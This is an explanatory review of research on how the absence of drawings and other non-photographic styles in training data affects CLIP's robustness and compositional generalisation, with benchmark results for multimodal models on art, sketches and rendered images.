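Accuracy on photographs is also low in absolute terms. The models are small by current standards, and two of the five natural sets contain photographs that researchers collected to be difficult. Comparing the models is more informative than looking at any single score.

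A model trained on LAION-Rand-57M did almost as well on renditions as one trained on LAION-Mix-13M, even though, by the classifiers' estimates, renditions make up only 8% to 14% of the random sample and 23% of the mixed set. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that the ambiguous images in the random sample also helped. Another explanation is that the classifiers tend to miss renditions. If the hand labels are right and renditions make up a fifth to a quarter of LAION, the random sample has between 11 and 14 million of them, and the two training sets are not very different.

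To compare models across training sizes, the researchers used a ratio that they call relative corrected accuracy:

relative corrected accuracy = accuracy after training on n natural images / accuracy after training on n random LAION images

A ratio of 1 means that removing all non-natural images made no difference. Using the table's averages for 57 million training images, the ratio on the cleaned tests is 39.72 / 36.99 = 1.07 for natural images and 17.81 / 39.58 = 0.45 for renditions. On individual test sets, the ratio was around 1 or higher for natural images and about 0.4 for most renditions, and it hardly changed across training sets of 4, 16, 30, 45 and 57 million images.

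Models trained only on natural images still learned something about renditions. Their average score of 17.81% is far above chance, since random guessing would score 0.1% on a test with 1,000 categories and 0.3% on one with 345. Mayilvahanan and colleagues write in their abstract that training on web-scale data "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization" (OOD stands for out-of-domain). The results better fit the more cautious summary on their project page, where they write that having renditions in the training set significantly influences CLIP's performance.

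### Effective robustness without renditions

Mayilvahanan and colleagues also compared their CLIP models with ResNets (an older type of network) trained on ImageNet. On shifted tests made of photographs, all the CLIP models had similar effective robustness, whatever mix of LAION images they were trained on. On ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, effective robustness depended heavily on the mix. The model trained on LAION-Natural had the lowest effective robustness and was much closer to the ResNets than the model trained on LAION-Rendition was.

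This suggests that CLIP's robustness has at least two causes. Varied photographs from the web seem to be enough to make a model robust to photographs from new sources, but the model also needs sketches in its training data to be robust to sketches.

The ImageNet networks are a fair baseline only if they have not learned from renditions. To check, the researchers removed images that might be renditions from ImageNet and trained new networks on the remaining million or so. These networks performed about the same as networks trained on random samples of ImageNet of the same size, so the few renditions in ImageNet do not seem to matter much.

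Shi, Carlini and Balashankar (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, had already criticised the usual way of measuring effective robustness, which predicts a model's accuracy on shifted data from its ImageNet accuracy alone. That makes sense for a model trained on ImageNet, but ImageNet covers only part of what a model trained on LAION has learned. They proposed making the prediction from several test sets that together cover the training data of all the models being compared. CLIP's advantage shrank under this measure. Mayilvahanan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by changing the training data instead of the measure, which makes it less likely that either result is an accident of method.

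### How many renditions to include

The researchers also used the mixed sets to look for the best balance between natural images and renditions. They kept the total number of images fixed, varied the share of renditions, and plotted each model's accuracy on natural images against its accuracy on renditions. They counted the model furthest from the plot's origin as the best overall.

The paper is inconsistent about the best ratio of renditions to natural images. The main text puts it between 1:3 and 1:1, which makes renditions 25% to 50% of the training set, but the figure caption puts it between 1:1 and 3:1, or 50% to 75%. One of them probably has the ratio backwards. Only an even split falls within both ranges, so a developer who wants a model to be equally competent in both domains could reasonably start there.

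The published accuracies for 57 million images are inconclusive. The mix with 16 million renditions is slightly further from the origin than the one with 13 million, but its ratio of renditions to other images is still only about 1:2.6. The researchers had no more renditions to add, so they could test an even split only with training sets of up to about 32 million images.

Which model is "best" also depends on its use. Distance from the origin treats the two domains as equally important, which would not suit an app that identifies garden plants. It can also favor models that do well in only one domain. The LAION-Mix-16M model, with 38.58% on natural images and 42.07% on renditions, is about 57 units from the origin. A model with 57% on natural images and zero on renditions would be about the same distance away.

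Another experiment kept the number of natural images fixed and added more and more renditions. Models that started with more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Photographs therefore teach a model something useful about drawings, perhaps the shape of a teapot. But a small number of renditions improved accuracy on renditions more than a much larger number of extra photographs did. Adding renditions also slightly improved accuracy on natural images, though the benefit soon tailed off.

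### Learning a style from a few paintings

In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) trained an image generator on about 9 million photographs after filtering out as much art as they could. They started with a collection of camera images, removed those whose captions mentioned art, and then removed those that CLIP matched closely to art-related terms. In a manual check of 10,000 images, the number containing art fell from 315 to about 70 after filtering, and most of those left were photographs of sculptures, installations and logos. Because CLIP could have brought in visual knowledge of art, they left it out of the generator and used a language model trained only on text instead.

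Ren and colleagues then taught the generator the styles of 17 artists, one at a time, using between 9 and 50 paintings by each. They compared it with Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose training set had around 600 million images. They estimate that about a third of those images contain artwork. When they asked people which of two pictures better matched an artist's style, 76.2% chose their generator's picture over one from Stable Diffusion prompted with the artist's name.

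Exposure to art still helped in other comparisons. People chose Ren and colleagues' generator only 31.5% of the time over Stable Diffusion with StyleAligned, a different technique, which copies the style of an example image. StyleAligned also worked much worse on the generator trained on photographs, where its style similarity score fell from 0.47 to 0.22.

Imitating one painter is a narrower task than recognising a teapot in any style of drawing, so these results do not contradict the poor scores of the model trained on LAION-Natural. They do suggest that a developer who knows which style is missing may need only a few examples of it to repair the weakness. They also complicate the argument about consent, because even if a developer built a generator without artists' work and asked permission before adding each style, anyone with a few dozen of an artist's paintings could add that artist's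 style without asking.

### Reasons for doubt

Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not match the objects in LAION-Natural with those in LAION-Rendition, and they expect the two sets to differ in subject as well as style. Some of the loss in performance on renditions could therefore come from subjects missing from LAION-Natural. This is unlikely to explain most of the loss, because DomainNet has the same 345 categories in every style, and the model trained on LAION-Natural did well on the natural tests, which include DomainNet's "real" images. If the model had rarely seen a teapot, it should have had trouble with photographs of teapots too. But an average over hundreds of categories could hide some in which missing subjects do explain the loss.

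Earlier research has found that image classifiers rely heavily on texture, whereas people easily recognise an object from its outline. Defining the domains by texture may therefore produce a bigger loss than defining them by medium would. Realistic 3D renders count as natural images here, so the result provides little evidence about them. Ambiguous images, such as collages, make up a large part of the web, but the result does not cover them. The researchers expect that images with both natural and drawn elements would help a model considerably, but they did not test this.

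It is also unclear whether a CLIP model trained on natural images fails to recognise the shapes in drawings or fails to match them with the right words. It might recognise the shapes but place the drawings far from any caption in its vector space. Researchers could test this by training a simple classifier on the model's image vectors for a few labelled sketches. If that restored most of the accuracy, the problem would mainly be in matching images with text. The finding that relatively few renditions are enough to improve accuracy would fit this explanation, but it would also fit a model that learns new shapes quickly.

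The largest training set had 57 million images, a seventh of what OpenAI used for CLIP. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the result to hold at larger scale because the ratio stayed at about 0.4 from 4 million images to 57 million, and the effects of mixing were also predictable across sizes. For other types of model, they rely on Fang and colleagues' finding that models trained on the same mix of images have similar effective robustness, even if their architectures or training objectives differ.

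These are good reasons to expect a gap at larger scale, but weaker reasons to expect a ratio of 0.4. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so once the model trained on ordinary web images nears that limit on a test, it has little room to improve. The model trained on natural images can keep catching up, which would raise the ratio. None of the models in the experiment was close to that limit.

A larger test looks feasible. The English-captioned part of LAION-5B has more than 2.3 billion images. If the strict classifier flagged 28% of them as natural, as it did in the smaller collection, more than 600 million images would be available, though removing duplicates could reduce the total substantially.

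### Later evidence

Later studies support parts of *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (October 2024). *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found that training CLIP on several other styles helps it with an unseen one, but does not fully make up for missing examples of that style.

Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, trained CLIP models further on labelled images in a few styles, then tested them on a style left out of that training. They measured each test image's similarity to its nearest match in LAION-400M, but this predicted accuracy fairly weakly. How closely CLIP matched the image with its correct label before the further training predicted accuracy much better. Accuracy was almost zero for some images that CLIP had matched poorly with their labels and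 close to perfect for those it had matched well.

Teterwak and colleagues conclude that having similar images in the training data is not enough, because the model must also have learned them well. In their study, further training on other styles did little for images that CLIP had initially matched poorly to their labels. However, their predictor is close to measuring whether CLIP could already label an image correctly. They also did not change CLIP's original training data, so their study cannot show what happens when a style is missing from it.

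*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* compared four CLIP models with the same architecture and different training sets. Their failure rates on ImageNet-R were all between 6.3% and 9.5%, and the paper suggests that the ability to handle artistic styles is largely independent of the training data. These results are compatible with the earlier finding because none of the four models was trained on a set without renditions. If a modest number of renditions is enough for good performance, models trained on different web collections should all do well, and comparing them would not show what happens without any.

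*AspectCLIP* (2026) still credits CLIP with "impressive robustness" to sketches, cartoons and renditions, and *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) still lists ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R as out-of-distribution tests. The out-of-distribution label is accurate for a model trained on ImageNet, which contains hardly any drawings. A CLIP model trained on the web has seen millions of drawings, so a good score on either test shows that it can recognise them, but not that it could have done so without training on them.

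## Whether variety of style helps with unseen styles

It is more common for a dataset to have drawings of some things but not others than for its makers to deliberately remove every drawing. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that has seen photographs of cats and dogs, but sketches only of cats, can recognise a sketch of a dog.

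This ability is called compositional generalisation: the model combines a subject and a style that it has seen separately but never together. Kempf and colleagues found that CLIP models can do this to some extent. However, the sketches of cats contributed little to the improvement, most of which came from pictures of cats and dogs in other styles.

### Four training sets

The researchers trained CLIP models from scratch on four kinds of training set, then tested them all on the same pictures. If sketches are the test style, the sets look like this:

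| Training set | Contents in the cats-and-dogs example |
|---|---|
| Photographs only | Photographs of cats and dogs |
| Photographs and some sketches | Photographs of cats and dogs, sketches of cats |
| Other styles, no sketches | Photographs, paintings, clipart, infographics and doodles of cats and dogs |
| Other styles and some sketches | Photographs, paintings, clipart, infographics and doodles of cats and dogs, sketches of cats |

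The real experiment used DomainNet's 345 categories. Fifteen of them, including banana, lion, saxophone and traffic light, took the place of the dog, and the other 330 took the place of the cat. Most of the photographs came from ImageNet-Captions, and DomainNet supplied the other styles and some extra photographs. The researchers repeated the experiment with each of DomainNet's five non-photographic styles as the test style.

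For each test style, the researchers kept the three sets with added pictures the same size, but the photographs-only set was slightly smaller. At test time, each model chose among all 345 category names, so random guessing would score 0.3%. The score is the average of the accuracies for the fifteen categories, so the largest categories don't dominate. DomainNet's category sizes are very uneven, and *Enhancing Compositional Generalization via Compositional Feature Alignment* (2024) reports that some combinations of style and category have only two images.

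### Results for five styles

The last row of this table shows how well a model did when its training set also included the fifteen tested categories in the test style.

| Training set | Clipart | Infographics | Paintings | Doodles (Quickdraw) | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 20.3% | 11.8% | 34.1% | 0.8% | 19.5% |
| Photographs, some categories in the test style | 17.1% | 10.8% | 31.4% | 2.0% | 19.2% |
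| Other styles, nothing in the test style | 27.4% | 13.6% | 33.8% | 4.8% | 30.1% |
| Other styles, some categories in the test style | 27.6% | 12.7% | 34.6% | 1.7% | 28.1% |
| All styles, all categories | 36.6% | 18.8% | 41.8% | 51.5% | 44.3% |

Adding other styles to the training data raised accuracy on sketches from 19.5% to 30.1%, even though the model was trained on no sketches from DomainNet. This closed about 43% of the gap to the 44.3% it reached when trained on sketches of everything. The added styles closed a similar share of the gap on clipart, but they helped only a little on infographics and not at all on paintings, so the evidence that variety helps comes mainly from two of the five styles. Paintings often have about as much detail as photographs, which may be why a model trained on photographs already did better on them than on any other style.

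Kempf and colleagues also added the styles one at a time. When clipart was the test style, sketches and doodles were the most useful first additions, but once the model had sketches, paintings and infographics helped more than doodles. The researchers suspect that a model learns similar things from sketches and doodles because both consist mostly of grey or black outlines. A few additions lowered accuracy slightly. The number of styles in a dataset is therefore a poor measure of its variety.

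The researchers added the missing pictures in steps, starting with 5% of them, to see how many were needed to close the remaining gap. For every style except doodles, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the number added. The models needed all of the pictures to reach their best score.

Other styles stopped helping once the training set included sketches of every category. Training on photographs and sketches alone then gave 50.3% on sketches, compared with 44.3% for training on all styles. Because the total size was fixed, the other styles probably left less room for sketches.

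### Why sketches of other things may not help

Adding sketches of 330 categories to the training data did not help the model recognize sketches of the remaining fifteen, although one would expect it to. When the training data also included other styles, accuracy on those fifteen fell from 30.1% to 28.1%. When it otherwise contained only photographs, accuracy barely changed (19.5% and 19.2%).

A fall of two points is small, since scores varied by about a point between training runs. The researchers repeated the clipart and sketch experiments with different image networks, photograph collections and training methods, giving 14 comparisons for each kind of training set. Adding some categories in the test style lowered accuracy in 11 of the 14 comparisons when the rest of the training set was photographs, but in only six when the rest included other styles. Partial exposure therefore seems to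 do some harm in a set of photographs, but could raise or lower accuracy in a more varied set.

Kempf and colleagues suggest that the model learns a shortcut. Every sketch in its training data shows one of the 330 categories, so it can learn that a sketch always belongs to one of them. The test sketches all show other categories, so this rule always gives the wrong answer there. In the example, the model would call a sketched dog a cat because the only sketches it was trained on were of cats.

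To test this, the researchers replaced DomainNet's sketches with ImageNet-Sketch images from categories outside DomainNet's 345. Learning to associate sketches with these new categories would not lower the model's accuracy, because their names were not among the possible answers. Accuracy on the fifteen tested categories rose from 28.1% to 36.9% with other styles present, and from 19.2% to 27.1% without them. The 36.9% is also well above the 30.1% for a model that had seen no sketches.

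A further experiment makes it less likely that the new sketches were better only for some other reason, such as covering a wider range of subjects. The researchers kept all the new sketches and varied how many of the 330 categories also appeared as sketches. With two exceptions, accuracy rose as fewer categories appeared as sketches, so sketches of the competing categories seemed to do harm.

The score may have improved to 36.9% even though the model still used the shortcut of favouring categories it had seen as sketches, because the test did not offer those categories as answers. People who use CLIP to sort pictures often can't leave those categories out. Kempf and colleagues acknowledge that avoiding the overlap may be impossible when nobody knows at training time what the model will have to recognise.

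They also suggest that compositional generalisation could explain why the CLIP models in the 2023 study lost little accuracy when trained without near-copies of the test images, though other factors could be responsible.

### Comparison with supervised classifiers

CLIP learns from captions, which might help it separate what a picture shows from how it was made. The researchers therefore trained ordinary classifiers on the same mixtures of pictures, with category labels instead of captions. Adding other styles helped these classifiers too, raising their accuracy from 15.0% to 27.4% on sketches and from 17.6% to 30.8% on clipart.

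Partial exposure to the test style lowered accuracy more for the classifiers than for CLIP. When the training data included other styles, adding some categories in the test style lowered the classifiers' accuracy from 27.4% to 22.2% on sketches and from 30.8% to 25.0% on clipart. Replacing the added sketches with sketches of unrelated categories raised accuracy on sketches to 30.1%. These results are stronger evidence of harm than CLIP's two-point fall, and they suggest that the shortcut does not depend on captions.

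In the paper's detailed results, CLIP was ahead of the classifiers on all five styles after training on photographs only. When the training set had every style except the test style, the classifiers were ahead on all but sketches. The main text nevertheless describes CLIP as consistently better, and attributes this to the richness of captions.

### The failure on Quickdraw

Doodles were by far the hardest style. CLIP models in the main experiment that were trained without doodles of the tested categories scored at most 4.8% on doodles, while a model trained with them scored 51.5%.

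Quickdraw's pictures are unusually sparse, with a few plain lines and none of the texture or shading of a painting. Players had only twenty seconds for each drawing, according to *Sketch-Omni* (2026), while contributors to another sketch collection had up to thirty minutes. The game stores each drawing as a series of points, which Peng and colleagues joined with smooth curves to make the images in DomainNet.

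However, the model could learn to recognise doodles, though what it learned did not carry over to new subjects. After training on all the other styles and on doodles of 330 categories, it correctly labelled 50.7% of doodles from those categories but only 1.7% of doodles from the other fifteen.

Kempf and colleagues first suspected that the captions were the problem. They had written them from templates, and about half named the style, as in "a doodle of a" followed by the category. The model might have learned to match doodles with the word "doodle" and learned less about their connection to other pictures of the same thing. CLIP's vectors for doodles did form a separate group, as this explanation predicts. The researchers then trained a new model with neutral words such as "image" and "picture" in every caption. Its vectors for doodles were closer to those for other styles, but accuracy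 on the unseen categories fell to 0.7%.

*Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition* (2026) used a different method and found a similar exception. It trained classifiers on 20 photographs per category plus pictures from an image generator prompted for particular styles. Adding the generated pictures considerably improved accuracy on clipart, paintings and sketches, but the improvement on Quickdraw was limited. The researchers think the generator probably could not produce such simple line drawings.

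### Shared features and circuits

Why do some styles help each other while others don't? One possibility is that a model generalises well only if it uses much of the same internal processing for both. In the ideal case, it would represent subject and style as separate parts that add up. If v stands for the vector the model gives a picture, then

v(sketch of a dog) = v(sketch of a cat) − v(photograph of a cat) + v(photograph of a dog)

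The first two terms on the right give the difference between a sketch and a photograph, and adding that difference to the vector for a photograph of a dog gives the vector for a sketch of a dog. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) proves that if a model's vectors have this additive structure, two combinations for each subject and each style are enough to recognise all the others. In the paper's tests, CLIP and DINO, a network trained without captions, recognised unseen combinations better than chance but imperfectly, which suggests that their vectors only partly have this structure.

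The same researchers, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), later proved in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* that, under certain conditions, a model cannot succeed on unseen combinations without this additive structure. One condition is that retraining on a different suitable set of examples leaves the model's predictions unchanged, which they accept is an idealisation. Among the real models they measured, those with more of the structure tended to do better on unseen combinations.

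Kempf and colleagues looked for shared processing in their own models in three ways, starting with the final image vectors. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a vector down into features of which only a few are active at once, to get 4,096 features. For each category, they found the features most often among the 20 most active in each style, and measured how many of these the test style shared with the others. Compared with training on photographs only, training on all the other styles increased the overlap by 7.1 percentage points for clipart and 4.1 for sketches.

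That increase fits the accuracy results, but the researchers measured it in different models. The autoencoder extracted poor features from the models trained mainly on ImageNet-Captions, so they used models trained on the larger CC12M collection instead.

The second measure was centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how a model arranges the same categories in two styles:

CKA = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L))

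Here K is a table of similarities between every pair of categories in one style, L is the same table for the other style, and HSIC measures how closely two tables vary together. The score rises if, for example, cats are close to dogs and far from tractors in both photographs and sketches. The researchers applied CKA to the layers before the final vector, using the model with neutral captions. Doodles had the lowest similarity to other styles, and the gap was wider for categories the model had not seen as doodles.

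The third measure compared circuits, the sets of connected neurons that contribute most to a particular answer. For each category in each style, the researchers estimated how much setting each neuron to zero would change the score for the correct answer. They kept the most important 10% of neurons in each layer and linked each one to the three earlier neurons that influenced it most. They then counted the neurons that two circuits shared and compared the patterns of links. Doodles scored 0.218 on the link comparison, while the other styles averaged 0.268. Doodles also shared the fewest neurons.

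Kempf and colleagues conclude that generalisation needs enough sharing in these intermediate steps, even if the final vectors look well aligned. A model with a largely separate circuit for doodles could recognise doodles of the categories it was trained on, but it could not apply what it had learned from photographs about other categories. This explains both Quickdraw scores, 50.7% and 1.7%.

The evidence is correlational, and the argument relies heavily on one unusual style, doodles. The difference in circuit similarity is modest, and doodles could have separate circuits simply because they look so different from everything else. A more direct test would be to force a model to share more of its processing and check whether accuracy improves, but the researchers did not do this.

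### What dataset makers can take from this

The most useful additions to a dataset are pictures that fill missing combinations of subject and style. Adding drawings of only a few subjects may not help with drawings of anything else. These experiments didn't test so small a set, since their partial sets covered 330 of 345 categories. But if sketches of 330 categories brought no reliable benefit for the other fifteen, sketches of ten or twenty seem unlikely to do much better. They could also bias a model toward those subjects whenever it receives a drawing.

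Drawings of unrelated subjects can help, as the rise to 36.9% shows, but the benefit depends on which answers the model has to choose between. A developer of an app that identifies birds in field sketches could reasonably add sketches of furniture to the training data, but should be wary of adding sketches of only half the bird species.

If sketches of a subject are hard to get, pictures of it in several other styles are a partial substitute. In *Bringing Equity to Classification*, Kaai, Hossain and Rambhatla (2023) studied categories that appear in only one style or source during training, and found that models recognise them extremely poorly in other styles or sources. They developed a training method that improved accuracy on these categories, but only if enough other categories appeared in several styles. Dataset makers who cannot find drawings of every subject may therefore still gain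 by covering many subjects in more than one style.

Variety also helped in experiments on simpler images. Uselis and colleagues (2025) trained networks on images such as coloured shapes and digits, controlling which combinations of properties appeared. Training on a wider range of combinations helped the networks with unseen ones, but training on more images of the same combinations did not. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) found that, with a fixed number of training images, image generators also benefited more from seeing more combinations than from seeing each one more often.

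Web crawls don't provide this coverage automatically. Uselis and colleagues found that most possible adjective-noun pairs never occur in LAION-400M's captions. Even ordinary-sounding pairs such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple" were rare or absent.

### Small training sets and familiar categories

Kempf and colleagues' training sets ranged from about 0.5 million to 10 million images, compared with 400 million for the original CLIP. The benefit of variety shrank as the photograph collection grew. Adding other styles to ImageNet-Captions improved accuracy on sketches by 10.6 points, but adding them to CC12M improved it by only 2.9 points, from 48.3% to 51.2%.

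This does not necessarily mean that variety matters less at larger scale. DomainNet's pictures made up a smaller share of the bigger training set, so they had less influence. The researchers also found many sketches and clipart images in CC12M, so the "photographs only" model had already been trained on drawings.

Another limit is that each score depends on only fifteen of DomainNet's categories, which cover common objects and animals. The researchers chose the fifteen from different groups, such as furniture, mammals and tools, to avoid an obvious bias, but a different fifteen could give somewhat different scores. The task was also to name one thing, so the experiments provide little evidence about pictures whose meaning depends on several objects, such as a comic strip.

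A larger test would need a web-scale collection sorted by style. Kempf and colleagues suggest extending the classifiers that separated LAION's natural images from its renditions, so that they also distinguish sketches, paintings and clipart. The researchers lacked the computing power to train on such a collection, but they expect their findings to hold because the trends were broadly similar across three photograph collections.

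Web-scale training provides some evidence about combinations of objects, though not about combinations of subject and style. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* tested CLIP models on images of objects that never appeared together in their training data, and accurately predicted how well the models would do. If the same is true of styles, a dataset maker might be able to estimate how well a model will handle sketches of dogs before collecting any.

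## Tests of multimodal models on art, drawings and renderings

The training experiments show how missing styles affect small CLIP models that pick one category name for each picture. Most people use larger multimodal models, which answer questions in words, and researchers have tested these on paintings, comics, sketches and diagrams. In 2023 the models did much worse on art than on photographs. By late 2026 the best of them correctly answered about 96% of a set of story questions about manga, though current models still misread large diagrams. Most of the tests use different questions for each kind of picture, so they cannot show how much of a low score is due to the medium.

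### Detectors trained on photographs

Wilber and colleagues ran an early test on their dataset of Behance artwork in 2017. They checked whether two object detectors trained on photographs, YOLO and SSD, and a ResNet-50 classifier trained on ImageNet could tell if a picture contained a bicycle, bird, car, cat, dog or person. For each object, they used 1,000 pictures that showed it and 1,000 that did not, all labeled by people.

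Each model's score is its average precision, which is higher when the model ranks pictures that contain the object above those that don't. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one would score about 0.5 here. SSD scored 0.880, YOLO 0.877 and ResNet-50 0.857 (without the "person" category). A classifier that Wilber and colleagues trained further on Behance artwork scored 0.945.

The detectors therefore did worse on art than the classifier trained on it, but they did not fail outright. Most of the objects they missed were in unusual styles. The classifier also had the advantage of training on the same collection, under the same labelling rules.

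In a second experiment, Wilber and colleagues trained a network to recognise nine subjects in a single medium and then tested it on other media, with 15,000 images for each combination of subject and medium. After training on ImageNet photographs, the network scored 82% on photographs, 60% on oil paintings, 52% on 3D graphics and 32% on comics. Random guessing would score 11%. A network trained on the six artistic media other than comics scored 69% on comics, but it also had more training images.

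The gap was much smaller for a network trained on comics, which scored 77% on comics and 62% on photographs. Some of this asymmetry may come from the network's earlier training, which probably used photographs.

Networks tested on an unfamiliar medium did best on subjects typical of that medium, such as flowers in watercolour or cars in 3D graphics, and worst on unusual ones, such as cars in watercolour. Wilber and colleagues suggest that artists have more freedom in how they portray subjects that are rare in a medium.

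### The first multimodal models

In *BenchLMM*, Cai, Song and colleagues (2023) tested models that answer questions in words. They collected 100 images each of cartoons, paintings, sketches, tattoos and handmade objects, and wrote questions about them. ChatGPT graded each answer from 0 to 1 by how close it was to the correct one.

| Model | Photographs | Cartoons | Paintings | Sketches | Handmade | Tattoos |
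|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 81.5% | 63.3% | 58.2% | 64.7% | 58.7% | 68.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 74.6% | 62.0% | 57.6% | 63.3% | 56.6% | 57.0% |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 72.7% | 59.0% | 59.3% | 57.5% | 57.1% | 61.4% |
| MiniGPT4-13B | 56.9% | 57.8% | 37.8% | 42.6% | 28.4% | 32.3% |

All ten models that Cai and colleagues tested scored lower on average in the five artistic styles than on photographs. GPT-4V, then OpenAI's best model, scored 81.5% on photographs and an average of 62.6% in the artistic styles. Cai and colleagues suggest that the models were fitted too closely to photographs.

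However, the questions differed between styles. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4V correctly counted two forks in a photograph but found only five of the seven elephants in a painting, and seven objects are harder to count than two in any medium.

The observed drop therefore combines two effects:

drop = (photograph score − score on the art questions if photographs showed the same scenes) + (that score − actual score on the art)

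GPT-4V's 18.9-point drop combines the difference in question difficulty with the effect of the medium. If the model would have scored 70% on the art questions with matching photographs, the medium would account for 7.4 points and the harder questions for the other 11.5. Nobody knows the true split because the matching photographs do not exist.

Cai and colleagues also found that models did better when prompted to identify the style of the image before answering. Rewording a prompt cannot add to what a model learned in training, so some of the original mistakes must have come from how the model used what it had learned.

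### Portraits in five kinds of image

*Q-Bench-Portrait* (2026) tested 25 models with questions about the quality of 2,765 portraits, one question per image. The set includes ordinary photographs, artificially degraded images, AI-generated portraits, artworks and computer graphics. The questions cover technical flaws such as blur, flaws typical of AI images such as malformed bodies, and aesthetic matters such as composition and mood.

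| Model | Photographs | Artworks | AI-generated | Computer graphics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL (32B) | 65.2% | 66.4% | 55.1% | 61.5% |
| Grok-4 | 64.2% | 64.3% | 54.3% | 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.7% | 64.0% | 50.9% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.2% | 64.0% | 46.5% | 54.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.6% | 47.0% | 55.6% | 52.2% |

Of the 25 models, 21 scored lower on AI-generated portraits than on photographs, and 23 scored lower on computer graphics, though sometimes by very little. But 23 scored higher on artworks than on photographs. If a shortage of non-photographic training images explained the low scores, the models should have scored lower on artworks too.

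The type of question is a more likely explanation for much of this pattern. Only AI-generated portraits have questions about AI-specific flaws, and artworks mostly have aesthetic questions. GPT-5.2 scored 47.2% on questions about AI-specific flaws and 63.1% on aesthetic questions, very close to its scores on AI-generated portraits and artworks respectively. Both types of question also test judgements of quality, so a model could fail them even if it correctly identifies who and what a portrait shows.

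### The same scene in several styles

A stronger design shows the same content in several media and asks the same questions each time. *SAVER* (Li, Kong and colleagues, 2025) did this with COCO photographs that each contained at least five labelled objects. A style-transfer program redrew every photograph as a cartoon, a video-game image, graffiti, a painting and a sketch. The researchers removed poor results by hand, leaving 1,800 images. Each redrawn image kept the labels of its original.

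They asked 13 models to describe each image in detail, then checked the descriptions for objects that were not there. They used two rates:

caption rate = captions that mention an absent object / all captions

mention rate = mentions of absent objects / all mentions of objects

This table gives the caption rate, for which lower is better. The last row is the plain average of all 13 models.

| Model | Photograph | Sketch | Painting | Graffiti | Game | Cartoon |
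|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.7% | 17.7% | 20.0% | 21.3% | 23.0% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 18.3% | 13.3% | 19.3% | 18.7% | 14.3% | 25.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 27.3% | 31.7% | 33.3% | 37.3% | 35.0% | 38.7% |
| Qwen-VL | 19.7% | 35.0% | 30.7% | 39.3% | 30.3% | 42.7% |
| Average of 13 models | 24.7% | 30.5% | 31.2% | 32.6% | 30.2% | 36.5% |

Each of the 13 models was compared on five styles against the original photographs. In 62 of these 65 comparisons, the model's captions mentioned absent objects more often for the styled images than for the photographs. Two of the three exceptions were Gemini 1.5 Pro's captions for sketches and game images, which mentioned absent objects less often.

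Those two exceptions may not mean that Gemini recognized objects better in the redrawn scenes. On sketches, 7.0% of the objects it mentioned were absent, compared with 6.2% on photographs. The two results are consistent if Gemini named fewer objects when it described a sketch. Measured by the share of mentioned objects that were absent, every model did worse in every redrawn style than on photographs.

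This is good evidence that redrawing a scene leads models to invent more objects, but it has some weaknesses as a test of how the medium affects models. The program may have blurred away a cup or added a bird, which would make the original photograph's labels wrong, though the hand check should have caught the worst cases. COCO is also a common training set, so some models may have done well on the originals because they had already learned from those photographs. A program that repaints a photograph also keeps its composition, whereas a cartoonist would leave some things out, exaggerate others and draw outlines that don't appear in photographs.

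The design also does not show what causes the gap. A sketch contains less information than a photograph, so models might do worse on sketches even if they had seen plenty of them in training. The CLIP models trained without renditions are better evidence of the cause, because only their training data differed. All 13 models that Li, Kong and colleagues tested are from 2024 or earlier, so their results cannot show how large the gap is today.

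*Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (2025) found a slight difference in the other direction. It used GPT-4o's image generator to remake the cartoon-like pictures in 45 test items as realistic ones. GPT-4o scored 2.2 percentage points lower on the realistic pictures in one version of the test and the same in the other. That gap amounts to only a question or two, so style probably made little difference to these items.

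Researchers have also applied the matched design to text. In *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026), models were given images of the same text in four styles: a standard font, the same font with inverted colours, a typewriter-like font and a handwriting font. The choice of font changed accuracy by up to 38 percentage points, and the handwriting font lowered it the most. In *Same Content, Different Answers* (2025), van Sprang, Samson and colleagues had found that colour and resolution affected performance but font did not. The results may differ because the earlier study measured whether a model's answers were consistent across formats, while the later one measured whether they were correct.

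Some benchmarks now mix styles without matching the content across them. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) describes a test with photorealistic, anime, oil-painting and science-fiction images, and about half the images in *LaViSA* (2026), a test of ambiguous sentences, are cartoons. Mixing styles keeps the total score from depending on a single style. But in the examples from *Seeing is Believing*, the photorealistic image shows a police officer in a classroom and the oil painting shows a boy with a square watermelon, so a difference in scores between styles could again reflect different content.

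### Seeing, knowing and reasoning

Even a matched test does not show why a model failed. Suppose a model cannot name the saint in a painting. It may have failed to detect the broken wheel beside her (a perception failure). It may have detected the wheel but never learned that it is the emblem of Catherine of Alexandria (a knowledge gap). Or it may have detected the wheel and learned what it stands for, but failed to connect the two (a reasoning failure). More paintings in the training data might help with the first problem, but the second calls for text about saints, and the third might need neither.

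*EduArt* (Spinaci, Klic and Colavizza, 2026) gave 12 models 871 art history questions written by people for students. About three-quarters came from Italian school exercises on Renaissance painting and the rest from an American exam for high-school students. The questions come in seven formats, including multiple choice, filling in blanks and finding wrong words in a text.

| Model | Average over seven formats | Multiple choice (one answer) |
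|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.8% | 95.7% |
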